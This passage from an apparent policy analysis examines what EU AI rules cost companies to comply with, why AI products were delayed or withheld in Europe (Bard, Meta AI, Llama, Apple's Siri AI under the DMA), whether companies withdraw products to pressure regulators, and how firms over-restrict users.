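The best-known estimates of *c* for high-risk systems date from 2021, when the Act was still a draft. The Commission put the cost at 6–10% of the investment in such a system, and called this a theoretical maximum because it assumed that companies were not already doing any of the required work. A study for the Commission by the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies put it as high as 17%. *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021), published that July, estimated that the Act would cost €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. Mueller's employer, the Center for Data Innovation, is a think tank that opposes heavy regulation of technology.

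The 17% came from CEPS, which objected to how Mueller used it. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) argues that he probably applied it to all AI investment, although only about a tenth of systems would be high-risk. It adds that even for those systems, the full 17% applied only to companies that did not already meet any of the requirements. Correcting the first error alone would reduce €31 billion to about €3 billion, or about €600 million a year, which is close to the top of the Commission's range of €100–500 million a year plus about €100 million for verification.

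Mueller also claimed that a small business with one high-risk product could pay up to €400,000. CEPS traced this to its own estimate that a quality management system, the set of procedures by which a company controls how it designs and tests products, costs €193,000–330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff thought it "misleading" to count this cost, since most companies making AI systems already had such procedures. That is a fair objection to an industry-wide total, but a start-up without the procedures still has to pay for them, and CEPS agreed that the sums matter to small firms. In 2025, Yew and colleagues still cited both disputed figures, the €400,000 and the 17%, as reasons to expect avoision.

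The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) says there were "no reliable calculations" of what the Act costs businesses, as most of it did not yet apply. It repeats the 2021 estimate of about €10,000 per high-risk system for a company with standard business procedures, plus €3,000–7,500 for verification in some cases. This is less than half the lowest figure that Mills attributes to the Commission, so even the official figures need to be read with care. The staff also estimated that costs would be 34% higher without technical standards, but they based this on a survey with 44 responses, and many respondents could not give a figure. When asked what made the Act hard to implement, 75% of those asked named ambiguous requirements and a lack of guidance. In the formula, these complaints concern *p* at least as much as *c*.

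For general-purpose models, The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimates that compliance would cost about €0.8 million for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and €1.4 million for one trained with 10^26, or 1.34% and 0.07% of the total investment. Most of this would pay for extra staff to test the model, outside evaluators and documentation. The Future Society wanted stricter rules, and it costed an early draft by the European Parliament that differs from the final Act. The percentages look especially small because the total investment includes the full price of the chips, which a developer would reuse for later models. The estimate also leaves out the cost of waiting and of legal uncertainty. Even so, the direct cost would have to be many times higher than estimated to rival the legal risk for a large developer. For the invented company, with €600 million at stake, spending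 €1.4 million is equivalent to a rise of about a quarter of a percentage point in the chance of a fine.

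## Geoblocking and delayed release in the EU and the UK

If legal uncertainty matters as much as these sums suggest, we can expect large developers to sometimes withhold products from Europe, most often where they are least sure of the law. GovAI's study of 375 releases shows how often Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic did so between June 2018 and May 2026, using the US as the baseline.

### How often companies hold models back

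| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Late or withheld releases, all four companies | 11% | 7% |
| Late or withheld releases, Meta | about 26% | about 15% |
| Wait for the highest-ranked model of the day | 71 days, for one model's web app | None |

Meta's rates are more than twice the overall rates, so the combined rate for the other three companies must be below 11% in the EU and 7% in the UK.

The 68 cases that GovAI analysed appear to be the EU and UK cases added together, since 11% and 7% of 375 are about 41 and 26. If so, a model held back from both markets counts twice, and the difference between the EU and the UK is about 15 releases. Those releases probably reflect fewer than 15 separate decisions, because one company policy can hold back several models at once.

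Few of the delays kept Europeans from the best model available. GovAI checked this using the Epoch Capabilities Index, research organisation Epoch AI's ranking of models. People in the UK never had to wait for the top-ranked model. People in the EU waited 71 days for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus while it ranked first, but developers there could use it through its API, the interface that lets other software call a model, as soon as Americans could.

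Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially where companies trained models on personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video seem to have faced greater barriers than text models, perhaps partly because a face or voice identifies a person more directly than most sentences do.

Delays became rarer over the period. In the first five months of 2026, GovAI found no publicly released model that came late to the EU or the UK. Companies offered some models, such as GPT-5.5 Cyber and Claude Mythos, only to selected organisations, and US export controls later made Anthropic withdraw two models. GovAI suggests that delays became rarer because developers had turned from research groups into commercial companies with proper compliance departments, or because regulators had by then explained how data protection law applies to language models, though both could be true.

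GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed releases. The Act's duties on general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the period studied, and the Commission could not fine providers for breaching them until August 2026. Developers have little reason to withhold products when they cannot be fined, so this result is weak evidence about what happens now that fines are possible. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that GovAI's researchers warned that enforcement could create barriers later.

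The press has at least once blamed the AI Act for a delay without strong evidence. When ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode came late to the EU in 2024, reports pointed to the Act's ban on AI that infers emotions. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) replied that the ban covers only workplaces and education, so its connection to the feature was unclear. OpenAI announced the EU launch on 22 October 2024, before the ban began to apply in February 2025. However, the think tank CEPA described real uncertainty about whether models that recognise emotion in speech, such as Advanced Voice Mode, would be legal.

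GovAI's sample leaves out every Chinese or European developer. It also leaves out Apple, which said in June 2024 that it would hold back its AI features in Europe. The sample may also miss products built on a model that is itself available. For example, TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* reports that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, reached the EU nine months after the US and in April 2025 appeared in only eight member states. A percentage of releases also counts a minor variant the same as a flagship, and a short delay the same as a refusal. If a company postponed a launch everywhere because of European law, a comparison with the US would not show the delay.

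The causes of the delays are harder to establish than their number, because GovAI worked from public sources, including the companies' own explanations, which may be incomplete. Its broad finding would hold even if many of its attributions were wrong. It attributes 56 of the 68 cases to regulation, and 22 of those attributions would have to be mistaken before regulation explained only half of the total. But "regulation" can cover a breach that a regulator had identified, an unresolved legal question, or a company's nervousness, and telling these apart requires looking at the individual cases.

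### Google Bard: a pause of about a month

In May 2023, Google told the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC), its lead EU authority, that it planned to launch its chatbot Bard in the EU in June. According to The Irish Times (2023), the DPC replied with detailed questions and Google paused the launch. The deputy commissioner, Graham Doyle, said the DPC had not seen an impact assessment. Gizmodo quotes him as saying Bard "will not now launch this week".

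Bard opened in the EU on 13 July, about four weeks later. Google had added clearer notices about how it used and stored people's data, and users could stop it from reviewing their conversations. Akin Gump's *Google announced it would roll out its AI chatbot, Bard* (2023) adds that users could opt out of certain uses of their data. Google also agreed to review the service after three months and send the DPC a report.

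The UK's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, asked for much the same documents in the same week. Bard was already open to British users. In a letter dated 15 June, the ICO (2023) asked Google for:

- its impact assessments for Bard and for PaLM 2, the model underneath it;
- the sources of personal data used to train PaLM 2;
- the filters that removed personal data from Bard's answers;
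- the number of complaints from people in the UK;
- any assessment of how likely children were to use the service.

The UK regulator gave Google three weeks to reply and mentioned the formal powers it could use if Google did not, but it did not ask Google to switch Bard off. The two regulators wanted similar information, but while Google prepared its answers, Bard was available in the UK and not in the EU.

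By the tests set out earlier, this was closer to the law working than to a perverse response. A regulator pointed to a missing document, the company changed the product, and the launch followed within weeks. But the DPC later opened an inquiry into whether PaLM 2 complied with the GDPR's privacy requirements, according to GZERO Media's *Ireland sniffs around Google's AI models*.

### Meta AI: eleven months without training

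Meta launched its assistant, Meta AI, in the US in 2023 and in the EU in March 2025. For much of the time between, Meta and the regulators argued over the related question of whether Meta could train its models on what Europeans had posted.

Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) in March 2024 that it planned to train its AI models on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram. From 22 May it sent Europeans more than two billion notifications and emails with a link to an objection form. In *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way*, Fratta (2024), a director of Meta's privacy policy team, explained that the company relied on legitimate interests as its legal basis, so it would use people's posts unless they objected. If someone objected before training began, Meta would leave their posts out of that round and all later ones.

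In its complaint to the DPC, the privacy campaign group noyb asked for an immediate decision to stop the processing, which it said would affect 300 million people. It also asked for a ban on using personal data for undefined "artificial intelligence technology" without opt-in consent.

Meta paused its plans to train generative AI on 14 June 2024. Accounts of why differ slightly. The DPC (2024) welcomed "the decision by Meta to pause", Fratta described a request from the DPC on behalf of the European authorities, and according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024), Meta "was ordered to pause". The ICO had also asked Meta to pause, according to its *Statement in response to Meta's plans to train generative AI* (2024).

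As Fratta described it, the DPC's request concerned training, but Meta also held back the assistant. Fratta wrote that without local information Meta could offer Europeans only "a second-rate experience", and that it therefore could not launch the assistant in Europe for the moment.

The DPC (2025) has described what followed. In September 2024 it asked the European Data Protection Board for a formal opinion, so that all the national authorities would apply the same standard. The Board replied in December with general criteria for judging AI models. Meta revised its plans, the other authorities commented, the DPC made recommendations, and Meta set 27 May 2025 as the date to start training. That was 347 days after the pause. The DPC credits the process with these changes, among others:

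- a simpler objection form, which worked inside the apps and in every European country;
- more than a year in which people could use it;
- a longer notice period, with information on how to make old posts private;
- filters on the training data and on the models' output, and steps to remove identifying details;
- updated risk assessments, and a report on how well the safeguards worked, due in October 2025.

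Noyb did not win opt-in consent, but the extra time was useful to people who wanted to object, because data is hard to delete after training.

Meta AI had arrived in the EU by then. Meta's *Europe, Meet Your Newest Assistant* (2025) announced a March launch in 41 European countries, limited to a chat function in six languages. McKay, in *Meta's AI Assistant Expands to 41 European Countries with Limited Capabilities*, reports that Meta had used no EU user data to train it. Meta had therefore launched without the data it had called essential nine months earlier. Perhaps it had decided that a second-rate assistant was better than none while rivals were signing up users, or perhaps doubts about the legality of the assistant itself had mattered more than Fratta indicated. Either way, his explanation was incomplete. Anyone coding the causes of delays from company statements would probably have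 been right to record "regulation", but would have been misled about the details.

Meta also complained that Google and OpenAI had already trained on Europeans' data. If it was right, Meta had to wait after announcing its plans, while its competitors avoided the delay by training quietly. Regulators did investigate some developers afterwards, as in the Irish inquiry into PaLM 2 and another, opened in April 2025, into X's use of public posts to train Grok, which the law firm Slaughter and May describes. But because a later inquiry does not take away a head start, a developer that watched these cases could reasonably conclude that it is better to train first and answer questions afterwards. The GDPR's duty to assess risks beforehand is meant to achieve the opposite.

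### The Llama licences: an exclusion with no end date

In July 2024, a month after the pause, Meta told Axios that it would not release its next multimodal Llama model in the EU because of the "unpredictable" regulatory environment. Multimodal models work with images, and sometimes audio or video, as well as text. Llama was Meta's family of models that anyone could download and build on under a fairly permissive licence. Axios reported that the difficulty was training on European customers' data under the GDPR, and that the AI Act was not the issue. Meta still planned to release a larger, text-only Llama in the EU and the multimodal model in the UK.

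Meta wrote the exclusion into its terms, starting with Llama 3.2. The licence gave no rights over the multimodal models to individuals domiciled in the EU or companies with their principal place of business there. Durner, in *Multi-modal Llama EU availability*, quotes the clause and found that Hugging Face, the site from which most developers download open models, was refusing EU downloads at Meta's instruction. The same clause came with Llama 3.3, which puzzled the Hugging Face user ptrdvn, in *Is EU use permitted with THIS model?*, because the model handled only text. Meta confirmed that it did. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* repeats the clause.

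People who only use a product built on these models are exempt. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* explains that a company based outside the EU may build a product on a multimodal Llama model and sell it to EU customers, and that staff in its EU office may do the work. Someone who lives in France and works directly for an American firm may use the model for that job, but not for a personal project. A start-up in Lyon may not build the same product, so it can lose French customers to a competitor in Boston.

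Excluding European developers from Meta's licence does not clearly protect anyone. The GDPR is concerned with the people whose photographs and posts went into the training data, and a licence granted years later changes nothing for them. EU users can still use the model through a foreign company's product. Meta may have benefited, since a regulator has less to order off the market if the company never offered the model in the EU. European developers lose out, but the GDPR was not mainly written to protect them, so the exclusion is a borderline case under the purpose test. It looks worse against the AI Act's aim of encouraging European companies to adopt AI.

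Regulators did not ask Meta to exclude EU developers in any of their published statements on the company, so it had no request to satisfy and no agreed changes to make. Unlike the delays to Bard and Meta AI, the exclusion had not ended by August 2026, more than a year after Meta had started training on Europeans' posts with the DPC's knowledge. The restricted models mattered less by then, because Meta had turned to a closed model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026).

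### Why the UK waited less

Companies skipped the UK less often than the EU. If the two posed the same legal risk, companies should have been readier to skip the UK, because it is the smaller market. One non-regulatory explanation is language, since a product built for Americans needs no translation in Britain but may need it for most of the EU. GovAI attributed nine cases across both markets to non-regulatory causes, of which language was only one, so language can explain at most nine of the roughly 15 extra EU cases, and probably fewer.

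Meta's training plans allow a closer comparison, because three regulators with similar laws dealt with them at about the same time. The third was in Brazil, whose data protection law borrows heavily from the GDPR. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) describes the Brazilian case.

| | EU | UK | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator's first step | Asked Meta to delay training | Asked Meta to pause | Suspended the new privacy policy |
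| How it ended | DPC recommendations, after an opinion from the European Data Protection Board | Meta changed its approach and decided to resume | Regulator lifted the suspension after negotiated fixes |
| Pause in training | June 2024 to May 2025 | June to September 2024 | Ended before October 2024 |
| Launch of Meta AI | March 2025 | October 2024 | October 2024 |

GovAI offers two explanations for the gap, stricter enforcement and slower clarification, and Brazil's experience suggests that slower clarification matters more. Brazil's regulator took the harshest first step of the three, a formal suspension. It had some reason to, because Meta had notified EU users of the change by email and in its apps, while Brazilians could learn of it only by looking in Meta's online privacy centre. Yet the dispute ended within months. Meta had a specific list of things to fix and one authority to satisfy,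 while in the EU it faced dozens of questions from regulators across the region, and the DPC wanted an agreed European position before it went ahead. This is limited evidence, from one company in one year, but it suggests that a quick refusal with reasons may delay a product less than a long consultation.

The UK regulator also gave Meta less clarity than the company suggested. *Meta to start using public posts on Facebook, Instagram in UK* (The Star, 2024) quotes Meta as saying that "clarity and certainty" from the regulator would bring its AI products to the UK much sooner. On the same day, the regulator, the ICO (2024), said that it had "not provided regulatory approval" and that Meta had to ensure and demonstrate that it was complying. Meta had learned that the ICO would monitor its plans rather than block them, which lowers the expected fine, but it knew little more than before about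 what the law requires.

The Open Rights Group had asked for a legally binding order against training without opt-in consent, and its *ICO fails UK Meta users* objected when the ICO let Meta proceed. British users did get an easier way to object and more time to do so. The DPC's list of concessions is longer, but the British statement gives only examples, and Meta may well have applied some of the European changes in both places. The evidence does not show how much extra protection the EU gained by waiting another eight months.

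A British government that wanted to regulate further would have to consider the size of its market. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of UK policy, warns that companies may leave if the UK imposes requirements they do not already meet elsewhere, and that strict, broad rules could deny people the technology without much reducing global risks. It recommends staying close to international commitments and to the EU's requirements for the most powerful systems. A developer that already complies with the EU's rules would spend little to meet matching British ones.

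### What Europeans lose and gain

Vera Jourová, the EU commissioner who led work on the GDPR, told CEPA that new technologies might arrive "one, two months, half a year later than somewhere else" because the EU wanted to be sure that they did people good. Bard's pause lasted about four weeks and the wait for the Claude website 71 days, both well under half a year. Meta AI arrived 18 months after its American launch, three times her upper limit, and the multimodal Llama models are still closed to EU developers.

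A long wait does not always harm users much, because they lose only the difference in value between the missing product and the best available substitute. As a hypothetical example, if someone would pay €20 a month for the leading chatbot and €15 for the next best, a 71-day wait costs that person about €12. Europeans without Meta AI could use ChatGPT or Gemini, so most of them probably lost little, although people who wanted an assistant inside WhatsApp had no close substitute. The loss is larger for a developer who has built a product on one model, since changing models means rebuilding and retesting the product.

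Users can also easily get round a block based on location. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI's video generator Sora was unavailable in both the EU and the UK when it launched. But a European user can appear to be somewhere else by using a VPN, a service that disguises a device's location. People who reach a product this way get it without the notices and controls that a regulator might have secured for a European version, so a block can leave them with less protection than a supervised launch would.

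A regulator's order can also lead a company to block its product. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority imposed an "urgent temporary limitation on processing" on OpenAI (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). OpenAI then had no European headquarters, so each national authority could deal with it separately. The company blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it that spring, after publishing fuller information about its use of personal data and giving people a way to object to training. The order led to concessions similar to those that followed the DPC's questions to Google, but it interrupted a service that people were already using. People who rely on a tool at work lose more when it disappears than people who have never had it, which is a reason for regulators to ask their questions before launch.

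The GDPR had already driven some businesses out of Europe. When it took effect in 2018, several American newspapers, including the *Los Angeles Times*, showed European visitors a notice in place of the news. A local paper earns almost nothing from readers in Europe, so even a small legal risk outweighed the income. Large AI developers sell subscriptions to Europeans and would lose far more income, so their threats to stay away permanently are less believable. Smaller developers with few European customers are in much the same position as the newspapers. GovAI's figures cover four of the largest companies in the industry, so they would not include a small developer that quietly left the EU off its list of supported countries.

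## Withdrawal as pressure on the regulator

Strategic withdrawal means withholding a product, or threatening to, in order to change a rule or the way regulators apply it. Large developers earn too much in Europe to leave it lightly, but they can hold back one product, giving up money now and hoping for a better rule later. A company that withholds a product only because it would lose money is not withdrawing strategically, since it would stay out even if nobody in government noticed.

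The invented company from the earlier example gains €24 million a year by launching at a 1% legal risk. Without the rule, it would save €20 million a year in compliance costs and €6 million in expected fines, so repeal would be worth €260 million over ten years, ignoring interest. Withholding the product for a year to press for repeal would cost €24 million, which is worthwhile if it raises the chance of repeal by more than 24/260, or about nine percentage points. If rivals launch in the meantime and take €30 million of its future business, the chance must rise by about 21 points.

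Threatening to withdraw a product is cheaper than withdrawing it, because the threat costs the company nothing if the regulator gives way. But the regulator will give way only if it believes the company would go through with it. A threat to leave a large market is harder to believe, though a company can instead withhold one feature and sell everything else as usual. A company that can restore a feature with a software update risks little by removing it, but the regulator also knows that the feature could be back within weeks and may decide to wait. Threats are weaker when rivals stay in the market, since users can switch to them. They are therefore strongest where users have no close substitute, as with an assistant built into a phone's operating system.

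### Apple, the Commission and the Digital Markets Act

The best-documented dispute of this kind concerns the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a competition law unrelated to AI safety. It applies only to "gatekeepers", companies that the European Commission has designated because many businesses depend on their platforms to reach customers. The Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A* lists Apple's designated services as the App Store, the Safari browser, and the operating systems of the iPhone (iOS) and iPad (iPadOS), but not the Mac's operating system.

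Article 6(7) requires a gatekeeper to give other companies free access to the same hardware and software features that its own products use, though it may take strictly necessary and proportionate measures to protect the integrity of its system. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeated breaches. Apple's sales were about $416 billion in its 2025 financial year, so the maximum for a first breach would be about $42 billion. By the end of 2025, Apple had received one fine under the DMA, €500 million over its App Store rules.

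Apple first withheld AI features because of this law in June 2024. It said it would not release Apple Intelligence, a set of tools for writing, images and notifications, in the EU that year because having to open its system might force it to weaken privacy and security. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, took this as an open admission that Apple was shutting out competitors.

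The tools launched in the US in late October 2024 and reached EU iPhones in April 2025. *Siri AI : votre iPhone en sera privé jusqu'au printemps 2027* (Aymeric, 2026) puts the gap at five months. The DMA was not amended in that time. The Commission issued two decisions in March 2025 on how Apple should open iOS, but they covered connected devices, such as smartwatches, and the handling of developers' requests.

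Apple's lawyers may have become more comfortable, or their doubts may never have been as serious as Apple suggested. Language is also part of the explanation. The tools worked only in English at first, and support for French, German, Italian and Spanish arrived in the same update as the EU launch. But language can't be the whole explanation, because Mac owners in the EU could use the English version from October.

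### The new Siri

On 8 June 2026 Apple unveiled Siri AI, a rebuilt version of its voice assistant, and said it would not come to iPhones or iPads in the EU that year. Stan (2026), in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*, noted that this time Apple gave no date for its release on those devices. EU customers would get Siri AI on Macs and the Vision Pro headset, but not on the Apple Watch, which can run it only when paired with an iPhone that has it.

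In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple says that under the regulators' "extreme interpretation" of the DMA, it would have to let any assistant read a user's messages and files, make purchases and control other apps as soon as Siri AI launched in the EU. The company adds that security researchers have already shown that attackers can hijack AI systems to steal passwords and photos. By its account, it designed an intermediary, the Trusted System Agent, to let rival assistants use the same features safely, but the Commission refused its offer to launch Siri AI and phase in the intermediary over 18 months.

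Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied the next day that the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only", because nothing in the DMA stopped Apple from launching new products. ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026) also quotes him as saying that Apple had only asked for an 18-month exemption, and that the Commission would not grant one, just as a police officer would not exempt a driver from the speed limit. The European Commission's Q&A adds that such an exemption would have been illegal and might have entrenched Apple in a new market.

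Apple and the Commission may well be describing the same plan. Apple would have launched at once and opened its system gradually, so for part of the 18 months Siri AI would have had access that rivals lacked. The Commission's concern about entrenchment is reasonable, because people who get used to one assistant may not try another. Apple's concern about security is also reasonable, and the Commission's treatment of Google a few weeks later lends it some support.

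Google had already built its Gemini assistant into Android phones in the EU. On 16 July the Commission issued binding measures under the same article, which require Google to give competing assistants equal access to Android's features. Users are to benefit from July 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis, finds the final measures softer than the April draft. Google may require rivals to be certified before they can use five features, including those for reading data across apps and acting inside them. In its decision on connected devices, the Commission had told Apple that a gatekeeper could not choose who benefits from Article 6(7). Wolters Kluwer thinks the more likely explanation for the change is that the Commission sees AI agents as riskier than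 smartwatches.

According to the same analysis, Google must meet most of its obligations by August 2027 and the one on wake words, the spoken phrases that summon an assistant, by August 2028. If Apple's 18 months had started when iOS 27 came out on 14 September 2026, they would have ended in March 2028, between the two deadlines. So Google got time to comply while its product was on sale, but Apple was refused time before launching.

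The Commission can answer that it gave Google no exemption. Google's duty has applied since March 2024, and decisions specifying how to meet a duty do not settle whether a company has breached it. But a company in Apple's position may not care much about the distinction. Daring Fireball's *The European Commission Ruled Months Ago That Google’s Integration of Gemini* (2026), a commentary sympathetic to Apple, describes Google as asking forgiveness and Apple as asking permission. Meta made a similar complaint about rivals that trained on Europeans' data without announcing it.

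Relations improved over the summer and autumn. Reuters' *EU says it held 'constructive' talks with Apple CEO Cook* reports that Tim Cook and Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, discussed Siri AI in a call around the end of June. By October, Apple was describing its work with the EU as constructive in its small print, according to mobiFlip's *Apple äußert sich zu Siri AI in der EU* (2026). The next month, mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026) reported second-hand that the outlook was better than the small print implied, and guessed that Siri AI would launch in spring 2027.

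In December 2026 Siri AI was still missing from EU iPhones and iPads. John Ternus, by then Apple's chief, said in Berlin that Apple wanted to offer it to everyone while preserving privacy and security, according to trend.at's *KI-Siri* (2026).

### Was Apple applying pressure?

According to Aymeric, Mark Gurman, a Bloomberg journalist who follows Apple closely, thinks Apple counted on its customers' frustration to turn opinion against the regulator. Van Genabith (2026), in *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa*, relays the same view and calls Apple's conduct blackmail. This is an informed reading of Apple's behaviour, but neither account cites an internal document to support it.

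Apple had at least two other reasons to hold back. Launching risked a fine, and it would oblige Apple to share the assistant's access to the phone with OpenAI, Google and others, which might cost Apple more than a year of Siri AI in the EU is worth. Withholding a feature also costs Apple fairly little, since Europeans go on buying iPhones without it. But Apple does lose sales of the HomeView, a new tablet with a speaker, which it has also kept off the EU market.

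Whatever the motive, the delay fits the definition of a perverse compliance response quite well. The DMA requires Apple to give rivals equal access to whatever its own assistant can do, so if that assistant gains no new abilities on EU iPhones, Apple owes rivals no new access. The delay serves part of the law's purpose, because Siri AI cannot crowd out competitors. But the Commission also wanted iPhone users to be able to choose among capable assistants, and the delay gives them no more choice than before. Daring Fireball points out that removing Gemini from Android in the EU would likewise be Google's easiest way to achieve equality.

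The case is weak evidence of how developers respond to safety rules. A duty to test a model or report incidents costs money, but it does not give competitors access to the product, so developers have one less reason to avoid it. The DMA also applies only to a short list of named companies, whereas the AI Act places duties on every provider of a general-purpose model. The case does show that a company can turn a missing feature into a public argument about a law. Markeviciute (2026) wrote in Euronews that the delay had made the DMA a consumer issue after years of debate among Brussels insiders. An AI developer could try the same with a safety rule if people wanted the missing product.

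### OpenAI's remark and Meta's letter

OpenAI came closest to doing so in May 2023. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in London that the company would try to comply with the AI Act, then a draft, but would stop operating in the EU if it could not. He was worried that the Act would class ChatGPT and GPT-4 as high-risk systems. Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner for the internal market, called this an attempt at blackmail. Two days after his remark, Altman wrote that OpenAI had "no plans to leave".

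The threat was hard to believe because the EU has about 450 million people, rivals would have taken OpenAI's customers, and no duty was due to apply for years. Altman had also made it conditional on OpenAI being unable to comply, so it can be read as a statement about technical limits. The final Act gave general-purpose models their own duties and did not treat them as high-risk in themselves, which is roughly what OpenAI had wanted. But OpenAI and larger companies had lobbied for this since 2022, and we can't tell whether two days of headlines affected the outcome.

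Meta's campaign in 2024 went further, because Meta was already withholding its multimodal Llama models from the EU. In September it organised an open letter in which it and dozens of other signatories, including Spotify and Ericsson, asked for quick and consistent decisions on using Europeans' data to train AI and warned that Europe would otherwise miss out. The letter cannot have prompted the European Data Protection Board's December opinion, because the Irish regulator had requested that opinion about two weeks before the letter appeared.

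### News in Canada

The clearest case of a company carrying out its threat in full comes from outside AI. Canada's Online News Act, passed in June 2023, requires the largest platforms to pay news publishers whose work appears on them. Meta and Google both threatened to remove news. Meta began blocking news on Facebook and Instagram for everyone in Canada that August, and the block was still in place two years later. Google settled in November for 100 million Canadian dollars a year and kept news links in its search engine.

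In *Old News, New Reality* (2024), the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a research group at McGill University and the University of Toronto, measured the effects of Meta's Canadian news ban after one year. Canadian news outlets had lost 85% of their engagement (likes, comments and shares) on Facebook and Instagram. They did not make up the loss elsewhere, so their engagement across all social media was down by 43%. About 30% of local outlets had stopped posting on social media altogether. Only 22% of Canadians knew about the ban, which suggests that it put less public pressure on the government than its scale would imply.

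Meta lost very little. It had said that news made up less than 3% of what people saw in their Facebook feeds, and Reuters reported that daily users in Canada and the time they spent on Facebook barely changed in the first weeks. The law was meant to support publishers, but they got no payment from Meta and could no longer reach readers on its platforms.

Meta had already tried this in Australia, where it blocked news for about a week in February 2021 and restored it after the government agreed to amend a similar law. One amendment required the treasurer to consider a platform's existing deals with publishers before applying the law to it.

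Meta's news block in Canada shows why it is hard to prove that a company withdrew a product to pressure the regulator. Its threat was credible because news earned it almost nothing, but for the same reason, removing news would have made sense even with no hope of changing the law. Withdrawing a valuable product would be better evidence of strategy, but a company is less likely to carry out that threat.

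### Signs an observer can check

Motives are hidden, but four facts are usually public, or become public in time.

- Did rivals launch under the same rule? If they did, the rule did not make launching impossible, though the rivals may have accepted more legal risk.
- Did the company ask the regulator for guidance? A company that wants to launch has a reason to ask how. One that wants the rule gone has less reason, unless it is asking for show.
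- Did the company withhold the same feature where no such rule exists? If so, something else was the main cause, such as an unfinished product.
- Did the company launch later without a change in the law? If so, the law alone was not preventing it.

| | Rivals launched | Asked for guidance | Withheld elsewhere | Launched later, law unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Intelligence, 2024 | Yes, Google | Said it would work with the Commission | No | Yes, after five months |
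| Siri AI, 2026 | Yes, Google | Yes, for months | No | Not by December 2026 |
| OpenAI's remark, 2023 | No rule yet in force | Lobbied lawmakers | Withheld nothing | Never left |
| Multimodal Llama, 2024 | Yes, including France's Mistral | Yes, on training data | No | Not by August 2026 |
| News in Canada, 2023 | Google stayed, after a deal | Said the rules could not fix the law | No | Not by August 2025 |

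The third sign is the most useful for Siri AI because Apple's Macs allow a nearly controlled comparison. An EU customer's Mac and iPhone use the same language and are both subject to the GDPR and the AI Act. Siri AI works on the Mac but not on the iPhone, and according to Aymeric it already answers in French on the Mac. The main legal difference is that the DMA covers the iPhone's operating system. This counts against mobiFlip's suggestion that Apple blamed the EU because Siri AI was unfinished, though missing languages such as German may have made the decision to withhold it from iPhones easier.

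The comparison shows that the DMA is the reason, but not whether Apple cannot comply or will not. The second sign favours Apple, which spent months in talks and brought a technical proposal, although the Commission disputes that the proposal was genuine. The first sign counts against it. The terms of an eventual launch would help settle this. If Apple gives rivals full access on the first day, it could probably have planned for that from the start. If the Commission accepts a certification system like Google's, it will have moved towards Apple's position, either because of the pressure or because Apple was right about the risks.

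For Apple Intelligence, the fourth sign points to caution or pressure rather than a legal barrier, and the five-month delay is short enough to fit either. Meta kept the Llama exclusion even after it could train on Europeans' posts, which was most of what its letter had asked for. If Meta had been using the exclusion to win concessions, one would expect it to have dropped the exclusion then. It seems more likely that Meta kept it out of legal caution or neglected to remove the clause.

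Companies reply that complaining about a law in public is ordinary advocacy. Nine months before announcing Siri AI, Apple (2025) recommended repealing the DMA in its response to a consultation the Commission had opened. It also published a statement for its European users on how the law was affecting its products. Trade unions and consumer groups campaign against laws in similar ways. A company that withheld a feature for honest legal reasons would still owe its customers an explanation, and that explanation would sound like a complaint, so none of the four signs is based on publicity. But this defence does not cover withholding. A consultation response takes nothing away from iPhone users, while a company that holds back a feature it could lawfully offer harms its customers to advance its campaign.

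## Blanket restrictions on features and users

Apple withheld Siri AI from its EU customers. Companies also restrict products by function or by type of user, and they often take away more than the rule requires.

### Why a company restricts too much

The law usually punishes companies for harming users but not for turning them away by mistake. A company whose chatbot encourages a 14-year-old to self-harm may face a fine or a lawsuit, while one that mistakenly turns away a 40-year-old loses only what that customer would have paid. Companies often can't tell the two users apart, because the text a chatbot receives reveals little about the age, location or purpose of the person typing.

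Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot has 9,000 adult users and 1,000 users under 18, whom the company must keep out. Software estimates each user's age from a selfie but makes mistakes, so the company must choose a cut-off and refuse anyone whose estimated age is below it. The company earns €10 a year from each adult it admits and loses an expected €500 in fines and damages for each minor it admits by mistake. The service is worth €30 a year to an adult who pays €10, so each adult the company refuses loses €20 a year.

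| Refuse anyone who looks under | Minors admitted | Adults refused | Cost to the company | Cost to the company and refused adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 150 | 450 | €79,500 | €88,500 |
| 21 | 40 | 1,350 | €33,500 | €60,500 |
| 25 | 5 | 2,700 | €29,500 | €83,500 |

The company does best with an age cut-off of 25, which shuts out 30% of its adult users. Compared with a cut-off of 21, this stops 35 more minors and turns away 1,350 more adults, or about 39 adults per minor. If the company also had to bear the adults' losses, it would choose 21. It would then refuse anyone with more than about a 6% chance of being a minor, instead of about 2%.

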